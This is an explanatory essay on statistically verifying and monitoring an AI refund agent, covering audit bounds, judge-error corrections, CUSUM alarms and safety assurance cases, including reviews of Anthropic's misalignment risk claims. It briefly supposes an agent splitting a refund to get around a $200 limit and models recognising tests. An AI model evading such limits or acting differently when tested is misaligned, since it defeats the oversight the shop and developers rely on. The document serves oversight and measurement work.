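Other researchers have applied such tests to companies that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial resellers and found, for instance, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. It warns that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the result covers only the prompts tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for the same kind of service that costs less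 to run.

These tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of them, a sample of 250 answers will contain about two bad ones. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Frequent testing needs a stricter threshold, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce more than one false alarm a day on average.

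A positive result shows that something about the service changed, but not whether refund decisions got worse. To check the decisions, the shop can regularly run a fixed set of past requests with known right answers, once with recorded tool replies and once with the live tools. If the agent does worse on the recorded replies by more than its usual variation, the model or the shop's own scaffold has probably changed. If it does worse only with the live tools, the shop should look for a changed tool or document. If both results hold steady while wrong decisions rise in daily use, the requests or the right answers have probably changed, and the shop needs to label a sample of new cases.

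## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

Labelling new cases costs money, so the shop has to decide how many are enough. Suppose it wants to claim that its refund agent makes a serious error, such as sending one customer's address to another, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. An auditor checks 50 of each day's decisions, chosen at random, at $4 each. Even if the auditor finds no serious errors, the shop needs about 60 days of audits to support the claim.

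### A clean record

Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in any one case. If errors are independent, the chance of *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is

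*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases, which cost $12,000 to audit.

The 95% means that an agent with a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Agents with lower error rates also often fail. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 audits without a serious error, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

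One serious error doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300. The shop has to count every case from the beginning. If it restarts the count after each error, an agent with a serious-error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually produce 3,000 clean cases in a row, after a little over a year on average.

### When the conditions fail

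The bound holds only if the audited cases match the requests the claim is about. Suppose the shop audits 3,000 cases in autumn, when bundle returns are 10% of requests, and finds no serious errors. Only 300 of those cases are bundle returns, so the agent could still be making serious errors on 1% of bundle returns. In January, when bundle returns are 35% of requests, that rate would mean 3.5 serious errors per 1,000 requests, so the autumn audits can't support the original claim in January.

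Errors also have to be independent. Suppose that on one day in 100 a fault in the order system mixes up customers' records, and 10% of that day's decisions contain a serious error. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the agent has a 55% chance of a clean record over 60 days, because those days may not include a bad one. The shop would have to audit for 300 days to bring that chance down to 5%. Auditing more decisions per day would hardly help, because it wouldn't make the audit any more likely to include a bad day.

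Grading mistakes can distort the result in either direction. If the auditor misses half of all serious errors, 3,000 clean audits support only a claim of at most 2 serious errors per 1,000 decisions. If the auditor wrongly flags 1 correct decision in 1,000, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of a clean record over 3,000 audits, so somebody has to recheck each flagged case. The shop can test the auditor by planting errors. By the same kind of bound, an auditor who finds all 30 of 30 planted errors probably catches at least 90% of such errors, so the shop would need about 3,300 clean audits instead of 3,000.

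Finally, all the audits have to concern the same agent. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the shop finishes collecting its evidence just as that model goes out of use. Halfway through each model's life, the shop has 1,500 clean cases, enough to claim an error rate of at most 1 in 500, but it has to start again from zero when the model changes.

Faster auditing solves this for a claim of 1 in 1,000 but not for much stricter ones. With 500 audits a day, the shop would have its 3,000 cases in six days, though they would cover only those six days of requests. It could also replay old requests before switching to the new model. But each version decides only 60,000 real requests in two months. If staff audited all of them and found no serious error, they could claim no better than 1 in 20,000.

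### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The shop could give earlier evidence partial credit. Suppose it counts each clean case from the previous version as half a case, each from the version before that as a quarter, and so on. After several replacements, it would start each new version with the equivalent of nearly 3,000 clean cases, so the claim would hold almost from the first day. If the weight fell to a tenth with each version back, instead of a half, it would start with only about 330. The audits can't show which fraction is right, because that depends on how similar the versions are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers much the same problem for insurers when a driverless-car company starts operating in new conditions.

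Engineers have known about this difficulty for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. They also calculated how far a good track record can take a buyer. If *n* earlier products from the same process all met their requirement, and the buyer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is

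(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After a year of successful updates every two months, the probability that the next version will also succeed is 7/8. To reach 99%, the shop would need 98 successful updates in a row, which would take about 16 years. Littlewood and Strigini thought even these figures were probably optimistic, because they are calculated as if each new product were another trial of the same kind.

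### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A refund agent needs only modest reliability, but the target for aircraft software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, far beyond what testing can show. Even software that meets this target would leave about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, by Littlewood and Strigini's figures, so the target isn't excessive. But the zero-failure bound requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies of the system about 340 years of continuous running. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, likewise concluded that statistical methods can't establish such reliability for software, with or without built-in redundancy.

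According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t*. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean audits would mean an even chance of a serious error in the next 3,000 requests, which the shop receives in three days. To be confident that a system will run without failing for much longer than the test, the observer must have been fairly confident in it beforehand.

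They then considered the usual ways around the problem, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears. In the data they examined from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testers find the frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A bad fix can also make the system worse.

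Another is redundancy. Suppose the shop has a second agent check every decision, and each agent makes serious errors in 1 case in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in a million. Now suppose all the errors fall in the hardest 1% of requests, where each agent is wrong 10% of the time. Both are then wrong in 1 case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict.

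Mathematical proof removes the need for millions of tests, but it applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real system. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. A limit on refunds is one such problem. If the payment software blocks any refund above $200, the agent can't pay $2,000 by mistake, however unreliable the model is. The shop then has to check that every payment passes through that software, which is much easier than estimating how often a model will choose the wrong amount.

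These arguments are somewhat weaker for AI agents because simulation is cheap. At 10 cents a run, the shop could simulate three million refund requests for $300,000, whereas receiving that many real ones would take more than eight years. The shop would still have to grade the results, and a clean record would support a claim of one in a million only for requests like the simulated ones.

### The evidence from driverless cars

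In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. They used US human drivers' record from 2013 as the benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Their results show how many miles the cars would have to drive:

| To show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
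|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving before offering them to the public, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step.

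Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo gathered most of those miles by carrying passengers, so they don't contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. Waymo's own later analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

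*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, adds independent evidence covering about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS researchers read descriptions of the incidents and counted 64 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68% below the human rate in the same places. With 64 crashes, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a margin of about 25% either side of Waymo's rate, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%.

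The evidence on injuries accumulated faster than the last row of the table suggests because the cars were much more than 20% safer. Smaller differences require far more miles, up to 215 billion for a 5% lower death rate. Deaths are still hard to assess on their own. Even if no one had died in a crash involving these cars, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo was driving roughly 200 million miles a year in early 2026, and at that pace the 11 billion miles in the last row would take more than 50 years.

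A good average may not hold in new places. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Pooling all the miles assumes that software updates didn't make the cars less safe.

The human benchmark changes too, as Kalra and Paddock warned. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. One study of insurance claims accounted for this by comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports the study's finding that Waymo's injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for all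 drivers. Better human-driven cars therefore explain little of the gap.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The refund shop can't wait for hundreds of millions of cases, but it already knows something about each new version from earlier versions and replayed requests. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with new audits. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as audit results come in.

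A full prior specifies far more than anyone at the shop believes. Staff may be 80% confident that the new version's serious-error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but have no more detailed view of where the rate lies. An analyst who fits a convenient curve to that belief adds confidence that nobody has evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits the stated belief.

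For the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. Write *θ* for the stated confidence, *ε* for 1 in 10,000 and *p* for 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean cases, confidence in the claim is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

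The number of clean audits needed to reach 95% depends heavily on *θ*:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean audits needed | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 66 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 35 |
| 90% | 830 | 17 |

If the staff were 80% confident beforehand, the shop could make its claim for the last 25 days of each model's two months. If they were 50% confident, the shop would need more audits than the zero-failure bound requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything the staff haven't stated.

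The method doesn't protect the shop if the 80% is too high. Audits alone can't easily justify that figure, because showing that even one earlier version had a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases. The shop would have to rely partly on other evidence, such as permissions that make some serious errors impossible. It also mustn't count the same audits twice, once to form the prior and again to update it.

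Under the worst prior, a single serious error reduces confidence in the claim to zero. The stated belief allows the true error rate to be zero, so this prior puts the whole 80% there, and the error rules that rate out. To get a useful answer, staff would have to state a further belief, for instance that the rate is at least 1 in 100,000.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument and the conditions that would void it. Some safety standards prescribe how developers should build and test software. An assurance case instead requires direct evidence that the finished system meets its goal, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked contractors for cases of this kind. For the refund agent, one might look like this:

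| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 decision in 1,000 contains a serious error |
| Argument | The audits are a random sample of real requests, the auditor catches at least 90% of serious errors, and the agent didn't change during the audits |
| Evidence | 3,300 audited decisions without a serious error, and 30 planted errors that the auditor found |
| Voiding conditions | A new model, tool, permission or refund policy; bundle returns above 10% of requests; a serious error |

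Writing the argument down lets other people challenge it. They could object that the auditor found the planted errors because they were obvious, or that no courier strike happened during the 66 days of audits. A serious error should void the case even though it doesn't disprove the claim, because the shop would no longer have enough audits to support the claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure but a much larger subject, the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's own models. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly in larger models and that models may recognise tests more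 often than Anthropic believes.

Unlike the refund shop's claim, few of these claims include a number that an audit could prove wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address the lack of structure, but not the lack of measurement methods.

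METR reviewed the misalignment part in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

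A safety argument that rests on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, so it needs a condition that voids it when they do. Anthropic had included a similar condition a year earlier. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its low-risk assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope.

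Such a condition works only if someone can tell when a model has passed the limit, and that is becoming harder. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends and information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

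A refund agent's assurance case can have the same weakness. Suppose the shop argues that its agent won't split a large refund into several small ones to get around the $200 limit, because it never has in 3,300 audits. A more capable model might find this workaround while trying to help a customer. If the payment software adds up all the refunds on an order before applying the limit, the argument no longer depends on whether the model can find the workaround.

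## Monitoring an agent in use

The shop's assurance case stops being valid when the model, the policy or the mix of requests changes, which can happen without anyone noticing. The shop monitors the agent to detect this. Software logs what the agent does, the shop selects some cases to check, a person or a model grades them, and a rule determines when the results are bad enough to raise an alarm.

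### Logging and sampling

A useful log lets a reviewer reconstruct any decision. For each refund request, the shop should keep the customer's message, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, every tool call and reply, the decision, the amount and the agent's confidence. AWS's guidance *Predictable task execution* also recommends comparing such records with a baseline. A team that monitors only its servers won't notice changes such as longer outputs or extra tool calls until a user runs into a failure. The team can track these changes without grading the agent's decisions. If the average number of tool calls per request jumps from four to six overnight, something has changed, even if the decisions are still right.

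The shop then has to choose which decisions to grade. A daily audit of 50 randomly chosen decisions costs $200. One day's sample is nearly useless by itself, because at a 2% error rate it contains one mistake on average. A month of audits gives an estimate of the error rate that is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

The shop may prefer to audit risky requests more heavily, but then it has to weight the results. Suppose over ten days it audits 300 of the 1,000 bundle returns and finds 60 mistakes (20%), and audits 200 of the 9,000 other requests and finds four (2%). Dividing 64 mistakes by 500 audits gives 12.8%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its share of requests gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. To weight the results later, the shop has to record how likely each case was to be audited. It also has to keep auditing some decisions in which the agent was confident,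 since deferral misses confident mistakes.

### When the right answer comes late or never

A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes, but few other kinds of agent work can be checked that quickly. Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide refunds. A customer who was wrongly refused may appeal after two weeks. A "lost" parcel may turn up a month after the shop has refunded it. If a customer lied about a broken lamp, the shop may never know. The shop therefore has to judge the agent's decisions using substitutes for the right answer, each with its own bias.

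| Substitute | When it arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random human audits | Days | Reviewers see only what is in the record and may lean towards the agent's decision |
| Customers' corrections | Hours to weeks | Customers report wrong refusals but seldom report overpayments |
| Reversals by staff | Days to weeks | Staff reopen only some cases, and reverse some correct refusals out of goodwill |
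| Later outcomes | Weeks, months or never | Many mistakes leave no visible outcome |
| Model judge | Minutes | The judge makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and may share them with the agent |

Complaints can fall while the agent gets worse. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 20 customers a day and wrongly pays another 20, and half of the wrongly refused customers complain. A model update makes it pay more readily, so it wrongly refuses only six a day but wrongly pays 60. Daily complaints drop from ten to three, while daily mistakes rise from 40 to 66. Surveys don't solve this. A participant in one of the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

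Because some mistakes come to light late, the most recent weeks look better than they were. If 60% of the evidence of a month's mistakes arrives within a month, last month's count is about 40% too low, and a graph of mistakes by month will seem to improve at the end even if the agent hasn't. The shop can avoid this by counting each month's mistakes after the same delay, but then it has to wait for the count. In hospital data, *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) found that a chart recording only whether each patient had a bad outcome within a fixed period ran about a year behind charts that record failures as they happen.

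Random audits have the least bias, and the shop can reduce it further by hiding the agent's decision until the reviewer has decided the case. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own labelling, where the form drew people towards the model judge's verdict by showing it to them.

### Correcting a model judge's error rate

A model judge can grade all 1,000 decisions a day, but it will miss some mistakes and flag some correct decisions. If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the judge's count of mistakes.

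Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong decisions (its true-positive rate) and 5% of right ones (its false-positive rate). Its false-negative rate is therefore 20%. If it flags 80 of the day's 1,000 decisions, the estimated error rate is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04.

The judge flagged 80 decisions, of which 32 were mistakes and 48 were right. The agent made about 40 mistakes in all. That estimate comes from the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for correcting estimates of how common a condition is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the form used here for failure rates.

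Uncorrected figures also understate changes in the error rate. If the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged decisions rises only from 6.5% to 8%, because most flags are false alarms in both cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the direction of the bias depends on how good the system is. This judge's raw count overstates errors when the agent's true error rate is below 20% and understates them when it is above 20%.

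The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. If the judge's false-positive rate is 6%, the estimate falls from 4% to 2.7%, and if it is 4%, the estimate rises to 5.3%. People have to grade a set of cases to measure those rates, and a set with 200 right decisions would measure a 5% false-positive rate only to within about three percentage points. The agent's error rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one of the rates was based on three labelled cases, three of four corrected figures were below zero.

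A weak judge makes this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge flags wrong decisions at nearly the same rate as right ones, because the correction divides by the difference between the two rates. If a judge flags 30% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones, each percentage point of error in the flagged share becomes ten points in the estimate.

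One pair of rates may also not fit every kind of request. The judge in the study of recommenders was wrong on 2.3% of items from a film catalogue but 21.8% of items from Amazon. A refund judge might be excellent on missing parcels and poor on bundles, and the shop would then need a separate pair of rates for each.

### Prediction-powered inference

The shop could combine the judge's many grades with a few human ones in a different way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that takes the error rate according to the judge and subtracts the judge's average excess on cases that people have also graded:

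estimate = judge's rate on all the other cases − (judge's rate − human rate) on the human-graded cases.

Suppose people grade a random 500 of 10,000 decisions over ten days and find 21 wrong (4.2%). The judge flags 42 of the same 500 (8.4%) and 760 of the other 9,500 (8.0%). Subtracting the judge's overcount on the graded decisions from its rate on the others gives an estimated error rate of 8.0% − (8.4% − 4.2%) = 3.8%. The shop doesn't have to estimate the judge's two error rates, but it must choose the 500 at random. It also must not use them to improve the judge's prompt, because that would make the judge more accurate on those cases than on the rest.

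According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor judge makes the method less efficient but doesn't make its results invalid. For rare mistakes, though, the loss of efficiency can be large enough that the shop would do better to ignore the judge. To avoid this, Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight, λ, between relying on the human grades alone and using the judge in full:

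estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the human-graded cases).

With the first judge above, the best λ is about 0.37, so the estimate is 4.2% + 0.37 × (8.0% − 8.4%), or about 4.1%. The table shows the 95% margins of error for a true error rate of 4%, calculated with the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

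| Method | Judge flags 80% of wrong and 5% of right decisions | Judge flags 90% of wrong and 1% of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human audits alone | ±1.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| The same, with the best weight | ±1.5 points | ±1.0 points |

The first judge is worth about 190 extra human audits over the ten days, but only if the shop uses the weight. A judge with few false alarms is worth far more, so the shop should reduce its judge's false alarms before adding more human graders.

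Which correction is better depends on whether the human-graded cases resemble the current ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the graded and current cases differ. If the shop graded cases in autumn, when the agent was wrong 4.7% of the time, and reused them in January, when it was wrong 12.2% of the time, prediction-powered inference would give about 10.3%. Rogan–Gladen would give 12.2% if the judge's two error rates hadn't changed, but they probably would have, because bundle returns were much more common in January. A shop that audits 50 fresh decisions every day doesn't need old grades, so it can use prediction-powered inference.

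### The CUSUM chart

An accurate estimate for the past month can still come too late. Suppose the agent's usual error rate is 2% and the shop wants to know as soon as possible if it rises to 4%. The simplest alarm is based on each day's audits alone. With 50 audits a day, an alarm set at five or more mistakes would go off by chance about once in 300 days at the usual rate. After the rise, it would still take about 20 days on average to go off, because most days would have fewer than five mistakes.

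A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from every audit. Each result changes a running total by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 4% than at 2%:

- a wrong decision adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- a right decision subtracts ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.021

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of mostly right decisions doesn't delay a later alarm. At a 2% error rate, there are 49 right decisions for each wrong one, and the total keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, there are only 24, and the total rises by an average of 0.0079 per audit.

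*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the same kind of chart for monitoring deaths and complications at a hospital. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) traces the chart's first major use to surgery, where it tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that a more elaborate version detected a lasting change in escalator maintenance data that a chart judging each observation alone missed entirely.

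To keep false alarms to at most about one in 10,000 audited cases, the shop can set the threshold at ln(10,000), or 9.21. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that Lorden used this rule in 1971 to show that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms have to be very rare. Detecting the rise to 4% then takes roughly 9.21/0.0079, or about 1,150 audits, which is 23 days at 50 audits a day. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each case supplies a certain amount of evidence on average, and a stricter limit on false alarms requires more evidence before the alarm.

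### Speed, false alarms and cost

Reducing false alarms delays detection relatively little. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 cases to one in 100,000 increases the delay from about 870 cases to 1,450.

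More audits set off the alarm sooner but cost money every day, even when nothing is wrong. If errors double, the agent makes 20 extra mistakes a day, which together cost $1,000. The table assumes that there is at most one false alarm in 200 days and that the shop fixes the problem as soon as the alarm goes off.

| Audits a day | Days to detect the rise | Yearly cost with one rise | Yearly cost with four rises |
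|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43 | $80,000 | $209,000 |
| 50 | 23 | $96,000 | $166,000 |
| 100 | 12 | $158,000 | $196,000 |

Auditing 50 cases a day makes sense if the agent's behaviour changes every few months, but is more than a stable agent needs.

The threshold of 9.21 is safe but higher than necessary. In practice it would produce less than one false alarm in a million cases. A shop that accepts one false alarm in 10,000 cases can use calculation or simulation to lower the threshold to about 4. It would then detect the rise in roughly 400 cases, or eight days. That is two weeks sooner and avoids about $15,000 in mistakes each time, with no extra audits.

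The chart is also designed to detect a change of a particular size. With the threshold at 9.21, a jump to 10% would set off the alarm in about four days, but a rise to only 3% would take around three months to do so. If the shop cares about smaller rises, it can run a second chart designed for them, though it will then get more false alarms overall.

A change in the mix of requests can also set off the alarm. The shop may want to know about such a change, but it calls for a different response than a faulty model. A risk-adjusted chart, which doctors use because some patients are sicker than others, compares each case with the risk expected for its kind. Suppose the shop sets the chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a mistake. A wrong decision on a missing parcel, where the agent normally errs 1% of the time, adds 0.68 to the total, while one on a bundle return, where it normally errs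 30% of the time, adds only 0.43. A right decision subtracts 0.01 for a missing parcel and 0.26 for a bundle return. The chart stays low in January if the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

The shop could also feed the judge's flags into a chart. The judge gives less information per decision than a human auditor, but it grades 1,000 decisions a day. Using the first judge above and the safe threshold, the chart would detect the doubling in the agent's errors in about a week instead of 23 days, with the same limit of one false alarm in 200 days. But the judge can change too. If its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6.5%, the number of flags would rise as much as if the agent's errors had doubled. The shop can use the human audits to find out which happened, so it makes sense to use the judge for early warning and people to confirm.

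### Checking a significance test every day

A manager might test every evening whether the agent's error rate so far differs from 2%, and act the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level. The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test at a time chosen in advance, and each additional test adds another chance of one. If the true error rate is still 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenings, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. If the manager never stops testing, a false alarm is certain eventually, because the observed rate fluctuates by chance and the manager acts the first time it is far enough from 2% to be significant.

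An anytime-valid test keeps its error limit however often people look. One version resembles a series of fair bets. The shop starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each wrong decision, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 after each right one. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the score isn't expected to grow. A score that starts at 1, can't be negative and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The shop can look after every audit and sound the alarm at 20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% for good. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 380 audits.

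The test works less well if the agent starts out fine and gets worse later. After 100 days at 2%, the score would typically have shrunk so far that a rise to 4% would take nearly three more months to detect. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) describes a remedy that goes back to Lorden. The shop starts a new test with every case and raises the alarm when any of the tests is positive. The CUSUM chart does this with a single running total, the logarithm of the highest score among these tests, and a threshold of 9.21 corresponds to a score of 10,000. The guarantee also changes, since the chart will eventually give a false alarm, though on average no more than once in 10,000 cases.

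### What organisations do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how practitioners evaluate agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people to check outputs, 16 (52%) used model judges and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. Twelve combined a model judge with human checks.

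All the interviewed teams that used a model judge paired it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and people also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. This is close to the sampling the refund shop needs. But the survey doesn't show how many teams sample enough high-confidence responses to detect a change. "Human checks" also covers arrangements as different as an expert testing an agent before launch and an engineer approving each action.

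Some of the human checking exists because teams have no quick way to learn the right answer. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for instance, gets feedback only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Pan and colleagues recruited mostly through professional networks and events, and the interviewed teams were mainly in the Americas. The figures also predate the most capable current agents, which can work for far longer between checks. The figures are therefore better evidence of how careful teams work than of how common each practice is now.

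Rao and colleagues at NIST looked for gaps in monitoring by reviewing 87 papers and holding three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and people from more than ten US agencies. Participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for action, and some said it was unclear what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. Others described logs scattered across systems, a shortage of reliable correct answers to check against, and the difficulty of reviewing logs that contain private data. Human review was hard to expand as fast as the use of agents grew. Several participants said full monitoring cost so much that organisations might skip it.

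The study records what experts said and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. The open questions listed in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks. A business like the refund shop can calculate much of the answer once it knows what mistakes and audits cost. Such calculations help much less when nobody can say what a right answer is, or when one failure could be a disaster.

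### When the monitoring itself fails

An alarm can fail to go off even when a model judge has found the problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering agent that their company, Lumivate, runs for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In an earlier count, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems.

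The judge had written down many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone. The choice of category didn't affect the alarm, because the automated check didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

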